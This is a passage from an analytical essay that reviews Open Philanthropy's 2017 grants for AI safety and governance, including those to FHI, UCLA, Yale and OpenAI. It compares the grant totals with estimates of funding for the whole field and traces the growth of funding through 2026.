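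Requests are a poor measure of influence, but the funder's own choices support the same conclusion. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser gave examples of work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, and none came from UCLA. Open Philanthropy's accompanying list of its governance grants shows no renewal for the school by then and no grant to another law school. This suggests that Open Philanthropy did not see the program as a model worth repeating. It doesn't prove that the program failed, since its fellows may have gone on to useful careers.

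### The Future of Humanity Institute

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452 (then worth $1,995,425) in general support for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, to make it more financially stable. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), the institute planned to put £1 million into its reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. The institute spent about £1 million a year, so the grant would raise its reserves from roughly four months of expenses to 16.

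Most of the institute's income came from academic grants, which arrived irregularly and unpredictably. With larger reserves, it could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

Beckstead, who investigated the grant, considered Bostrom unusually original and thought *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. He hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output. He also valued the other researchers' breadth and philosophical skill, and the institute's technical work with DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions. It did not mention on the grant page that Beckstead had once worked at the institute.

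Open Philanthropy published its doubts about the institute. Bostrom seemed responsible for much of the institute's most important work, but his own research already had funding and he gave junior staff limited guidance. Doubling the budget might therefore add much less than double the value. The funder also worried that the institute had little policy experience and limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology.

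Dafoe's group partly answers the worry about Bostrom. Dafoe was a second senior figure at the institute who could build a team, and that team produced much of the institute's later work on governance. But he brought his own grants, so the group's work is little evidence of what the £1 million in reserves achieved. In its 2020 list, Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35% of the 2017 grant had supported governance, because the institute also worked on subjects such as pandemics.

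Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to give the Future of Humanity Institute far more. GovAI's 2018 report mentions a new £13.3 million award to the institute, about eight times the 2017 grant. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 list of concerns did not include the institute's relationship with Oxford. Reserves protect an employer against a late grant, but they help little if its parent institution won't let it hire. The institute acknowledged in its final report that it might have needed to put more effort into university politics and faculty relations, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. GovAI had left before the institute closed, so the most successful part of the governance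 work survived.

### Grants that might do harm

Muehlhauser's 2020 review explains most clearly why Open Philanthropy kept funding research and training instead of campaigning for particular policies. He described the problem of sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might increase that risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

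He used a simple calculation to show how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose the chance of doing nothing is only 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. Hits-based giving can succeed even when many grants do nothing, but harmful grants offset the benefits of the successful ones.

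Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical research. It is a good reason to start with scholars, who can help a funder find out which goals are worth pursuing. But research can have the same problem. If talk of an arms race can help start one, as Dafoe warned, then a widely read report on a rival country's AI plans could do some harm, even if its author is careful.

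Open Philanthropy tried to reach government more directly with a fourth grant from 2017, which gave $260,000 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for outreach by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary. Danzig had already drafted a manuscript on the dangers of advanced technology and had an audience that trusted him, so a small grant could produce results quickly. The money would help him revise and publish the manuscript, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The resulting report, *Technology Roulette*, dealt with the risk of losing control of advanced technology, and Open Philanthropy followed it with a further $400,352 in 2018. Muehlhauser included Danzig's 2018 writing among his examples of helpful work.

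Most of Open Philanthropy's later money went in this direction. Its 2020 list includes many think tanks and training programs for officials, such as the Wilson Center's seminars for congressional staff. The largest commitment was to launch CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Toner joined. Good Ventures records that it was $55 million over five years, and that CSET was launched under a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency.

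### What might have happened anyway

The funder's recent accounts of its early work are favorable. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2025) explains that few interventions had looked obviously useful, so Open Philanthropy paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and gave grantees a lot of freedom. It also deliberately funded people who disagreed with one another. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the organisation with having "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, but admits that the early grants felt highly speculative and that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held the work back.

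Its main example is a training program that now trains around 100 researchers at a time. The program received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project by a few people connected to a student initiative at Stanford. That growth is impressive, but a funder looking back over a decade of grants can find a success to cite. A fair test would count the UCLA program as well as GovAI.

Such a test is awkward for Open Philanthropy because its grants made the most difference where the results look weakest. UCLA's AI fellowships and website probably wouldn't have existed without its money. Dafoe already had a group, a draft agenda and another willing funder. The Future of Humanity Institute had support from the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several private donors. Interest in the subject was also growing for reasons unrelated to these grants. Dafoe pointed to *Superintelligence*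 and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

Still, the Yale gifts look like very good value. Including the 2018 grant to Oxford, Open Philanthropy spent about $729,000 on Dafoe's work in those two years, less than half the cost of the UCLA program. If that money helped GovAI start even a year earlier, the field gained an extra year of training before governments began asking for advice.

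## Adding up the year and comparing it with the field

Open Philanthropy made at least twelve AI grants dated 2017, worth $43.5 million in total. Karnofsky's official figure for the year was about $40 million. The annual rate in the table is each grant's total divided by the number of years the grant covered, so that readers can compare a four-year grant with one year of spending.

| Recipient | Award date | Total | Years | Annual rate |
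|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 | $10,000,000 |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 | $1,250,000 |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | May or July 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 | $600,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | not stated | – |
| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 | 3 | $512,074 |
| UC Berkeley (Levine and Dragan) | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 | $362,504 |
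| Stanford (Liang) | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 | $334,400 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | July 2017 | $403,890 | not stated | – |
| Yale (Dafoe) | July 2017 | $299,320 | not stated | – |
| Center for a New American Security (Danzig) | 2017 | $260,000 | not stated | – |
| Stanford (Liang's planning grant) | March 2017 | $25,000 | not stated | – |
| Distill, an online machine learning journal | March 2017 | $25,000 | not stated | – |
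| **Total** | | **$43,482,473** | | **$13,058,978** |

The total annual rate leaves out six grants, worth about $3 million together, that had no stated length.

The table may be missing a few grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that the public databases include the vast majority of grants, but some are left out because publicity can put a grantee at risk or make its work less effective. Open Philanthropy also filed some relevant grants under other headings. In a copy of the grants data that the GitHub user riceissa (2017) saved that August, $100,000 for the Future of Life Institute is listed under global catastrophic risks instead of AI. That grant is dated March 2016, so it doesn't belong in the table, but a similar one from 2017 would be easy to overlook.

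### Why the official total is lower

Most of the gap comes from two grants that Karnofsky counted toward 2016. His total of approximately $11 million for that year included $2.4 million for Montreal and about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute. Without them, the 2017 grants come to $39.1 million, which rounds to his figure for 2017.

The 2016 numbers confirm this. In riceissa's copy, the AI grants dated 2016 total $6.6 million: the large grant to CHAI, the first MIRI grant, and small ones to George Mason University, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the forecasting project AI Impacts. Adding the grants to Montreal and the Future of Humanity Institute brings the total to $10.9 million. Karnofsky's account of 2017 also fits. He named three technical grants, to MIRI, Berkeley and Liang, worth $6.5 million in total, and left out Montreal, although its grant was larger than Berkeley's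 or Liang's.

Outside AI, Karnofsky also counted a $16 million grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2016, although its date in the database is January 2017.

The dates differ because Karnofsky counted a grant once he and Tuna had approved it. The outside funder then had to approve it too, which Open Philanthropy expected to take a few weeks for a standard American charity but perhaps a few months for a university or a foreign organisation. The Montreal and Oxford grants went to foreign universities, so a delay into the next year is unsurprising.

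Publication could take even longer. The August 2017 copy has only five of that year's AI grants and lacks both of Liang's, which date from March and May. Award dates can also differ between records. Open Philanthropy's description on the Good Ventures website dates the Montreal grant to May, while riceissa's copy gives July.

### One grant and the rest of the program

By Karnofsky's count, Open Philanthropy's AI giving nearly quadrupled, from $11 million in 2016 to $40 million in 2017. OpenAI accounts for three quarters of the 2017 figure, and the remaining $10 million or so was slightly less than Open Philanthropy had recommended for AI in 2016. When grants are counted by award date, however, giving outside OpenAI doubled, from $6.6 million to $13.5 million.

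Karnofsky's method is better for judging the program because it shows when the leadership made its decisions. By that measure, the total for grants other than OpenAI's did not grow from 2016 to 2017. The number of these grants rose from seven to nine, so their average size fell.

OpenAI also distorts the comparison with Open Philanthropy's other main causes. The figures below are Karnofsky's, in millions of dollars.

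| Focus area | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | 11 | 40 |
| Criminal justice reform | 20 | 20 |
| Farm animal welfare | 15 | 20 |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | 21 | 15 |
| **Total** | **67** | **95** |

AI received about 42% of the money for these four causes in 2017. Without the OpenAI grant, it would have received about 15%, the smallest share of the four, as in 2016. Karnofsky had forecast $70 million to $90 million for the four causes. The actual total exceeded that range, but it would have been $65 million without the OpenAI grant.

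The year's totals are poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had moved its whole program toward AI. GiveWell's top charities and incubation grants received about $90 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, more than twice the amount for AI. Karnofsky tentatively expected to recommend large sums for work on the long-term future eventually, but he thought this work was generally less ready for funding than work on present-day problems.

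Governance received little of the AI money. The grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, UCLA, Yale and the Center for a New American Security total $4.1 million, which is 9% of the table's total, or 30% if OpenAI is excluded. Open Philanthropy later attributed at most 35% of the Future of Humanity Institute's grant to governance. Counting only that portion lowers the shares to about 6% and 21%. Some of OpenAI's general support may also have paid for policy work, but the grant doesn't show how much.

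### How large was the field?

The best estimates from the time are Sebastian Farquhar's, in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and tried to count money in the year the work happened. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the share of its budget that went to it.

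| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all of the spending. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had relevant programs, many of them small projects that the Future of Life Institute funded. Farquhar called his 2017 forecast, which later writers sometimes quote as about $9 million, "a very loose guess". Dewey commented on the article or helped gather its data, so it is not a fully independent check on Open Philanthropy's picture of the field.

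Most of the $43.5 million was for later years, so it isn't directly comparable with this forecast. The annual rates are closer to what Farquhar measured. With OpenAI, the rate is $13.1 million, which is more than his forecast for the entire field. Without it, the rate is $3.1 million, or 29% of the forecast. Both comparisons need correcting before they are meaningful.

The higher figure is questionable because OpenAI could spend its grant on anything. Farquhar thought the lab probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. He allowed $300,000 a year for each researcher in industry, including computing costs. On those assumptions, OpenAI was spending $150,000 to $450,000 a year on safety research. Open Philanthropy was now giving it $10 million a year, so even if the lab hired safety researchers quickly, most of the grant would probably have supported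 work that Farquhar did not count.

The lower figure has a timing problem, because the MIRI and Berkeley grants date from October and at most three months of each fell in 2017. If the five smaller grants with stated lengths began in their award months (assuming May for Montreal) and the recipients spent the money evenly, only about $1.4 million of the $3.1 million would belong to 2017.

Older grants were still paying for work, however. CHAI's five-year grant was worth $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy had also funded part of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round. Farquhar assumed that those recipients would spend 31% of their money in 2017, which makes Open Philanthropy's share about $370,000. Including both grants brings the total to $2.8 million, or roughly a quarter of the forecast.

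A quarter is a more sensible estimate of Open Philanthropy's share outside OpenAI. It could be too low because it leaves out the six grants without stated lengths, including the one to the Future of Humanity Institute. It could also be too high, since new centers might have hired slowly and spent less than their annual rate. The field was also probably larger than $10.5 million, because the forecast omitted Bengio's new center and the next round of Future of Life Institute grants.

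In his article, Farquhar also found that budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20% in 2016, while the field as a whole doubled. He worried that this would leave gaps in advice for policymakers. The UCLA and Yale grants addressed that shortage directly. Farquhar also wanted the community to help the new academic centers recruit and keep excellent people, which was close to Dewey's plan.

### Who else was paying?

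The field also had money from other sources. When Farquhar wrote in February 2017, the Future of Life Institute had just announced a second round of grants. The MIT Media Lab had also announced a $27 million center, but its exact plans were unclear, and he did not know how much of its work would count as AI safety work.

Several new sources of funding appeared during the year, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early supporter of the field, began funding grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy also funded to assist CHAI. Effective Altruism Funds launched the Long-Term Future Fund, which let smaller donors pool their gifts. A number of people who became rich from rising cryptocurrency prices donated to MIRI.

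Companies paid for safety research through salaries. Farquhar thought Google DeepMind probably had the second-largest technical safety group after MIRI, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had joined at the end of 2016. At $300,000 each, they would cost roughly $1 million a year. He warned that counting such spending could exaggerate the growth in research. If a researcher left a lightly funded nonprofit post for OpenAI, the cost in his model might rise tenfold while the research stayed much the same.

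These sources weaken the claim that few others were willing to pay, but Open Philanthropy was still not easy to replace. Tallinn and the cryptocurrency donors gave mainly through organisations already in the AI safety community, so a machine learning professor at Stanford or Berkeley who wanted four years of support had fewer places to ask. Farquhar also feared a "funding cliff" in 2018, when the first Future of Life Institute grants and some of the Future of Humanity Institute's academic funding would end. Grants of three to five years helped protect their recipients from this.

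### Relying on one funder

A field that depends on one funder can inherit that funder's mistakes, and its researchers have a reason to avoid criticising the funder or choosing topics it dislikes. These concerns were serious in 2017 because Open Philanthropy took advice from a small circle of people.

Recipients depended on Open Philanthropy to different degrees. Liang would still have been a Stanford professor if the money had stopped. The UCLA program's fellows were in a weaker position because their posts existed for the program. MIRI was in between, since it had other donors.

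Open Philanthropy has itself since made much of the case against concentrated funding. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) described Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and said that other funders could correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots. It gave the example of Open Philanthropy being slow to act on its view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more valuable. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was trying to catch up, and another donor fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting some of that work in the meantime.

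It also explained why money from different donors is especially useful in policy. Some conservative groups that might do good work on AI were a poor fit for Good Ventures, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Many of its leading grantees wanted less than half their money from any single source.

Open Philanthropy estimated that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. The estimate warrants some caution because Open Philanthropy was asking those donors to give. But Open Philanthropy was also admitting that one large funder was leaving good projects unfunded.

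If academic research on AI risk had not depended on Open Philanthropy in 2017, there would probably have been less of it. Few other donors had shown that they would pay for several years of work by professors who were new to the subject. This is a good defense of the early grants, but it gets weaker as a field grows. A funder that succeeds in building a field should find it easier to attract other donors, and should need less control over which ideas get funded.

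Because there were so few large funders, an outside assessment would have been especially valuable. During 2017 Open Philanthropy completed an internal "portfolio review" of its AI grants, covering their impact, the lessons learned and what staff expected next. Farm animal welfare was the only other area with a completed review. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy might publish summaries later, but the AI review remains unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot see which grants staff found disappointing while they still had time to change course.

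### The money in 2026

The program is now many times larger than in 2017. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field building. The organization was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about eight times the total of the grants in the 2017 table.

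Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. It expects to keep refusing many good proposals and still says staff time is the main limit on its work.

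The rest of the field has also grown. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, though it counts a somewhat different set of grants than the funder does in its own total. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, was the next largest funder at $60 million. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million.

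Based on the digest's estimates, Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three quarters of the funding in 2025 and somewhat more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These shares are approximate because the table counts some money in more than one row and excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams. Much of the expected change comes from Longview, at $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million.

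More donors won't necessarily mean more independent sources of money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth both depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If so, a crash in that value could leave several funders with less money at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, also links the next wave of funding to stock market listings by AI companies.

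Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. It is not yet clear how much of that will go to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.
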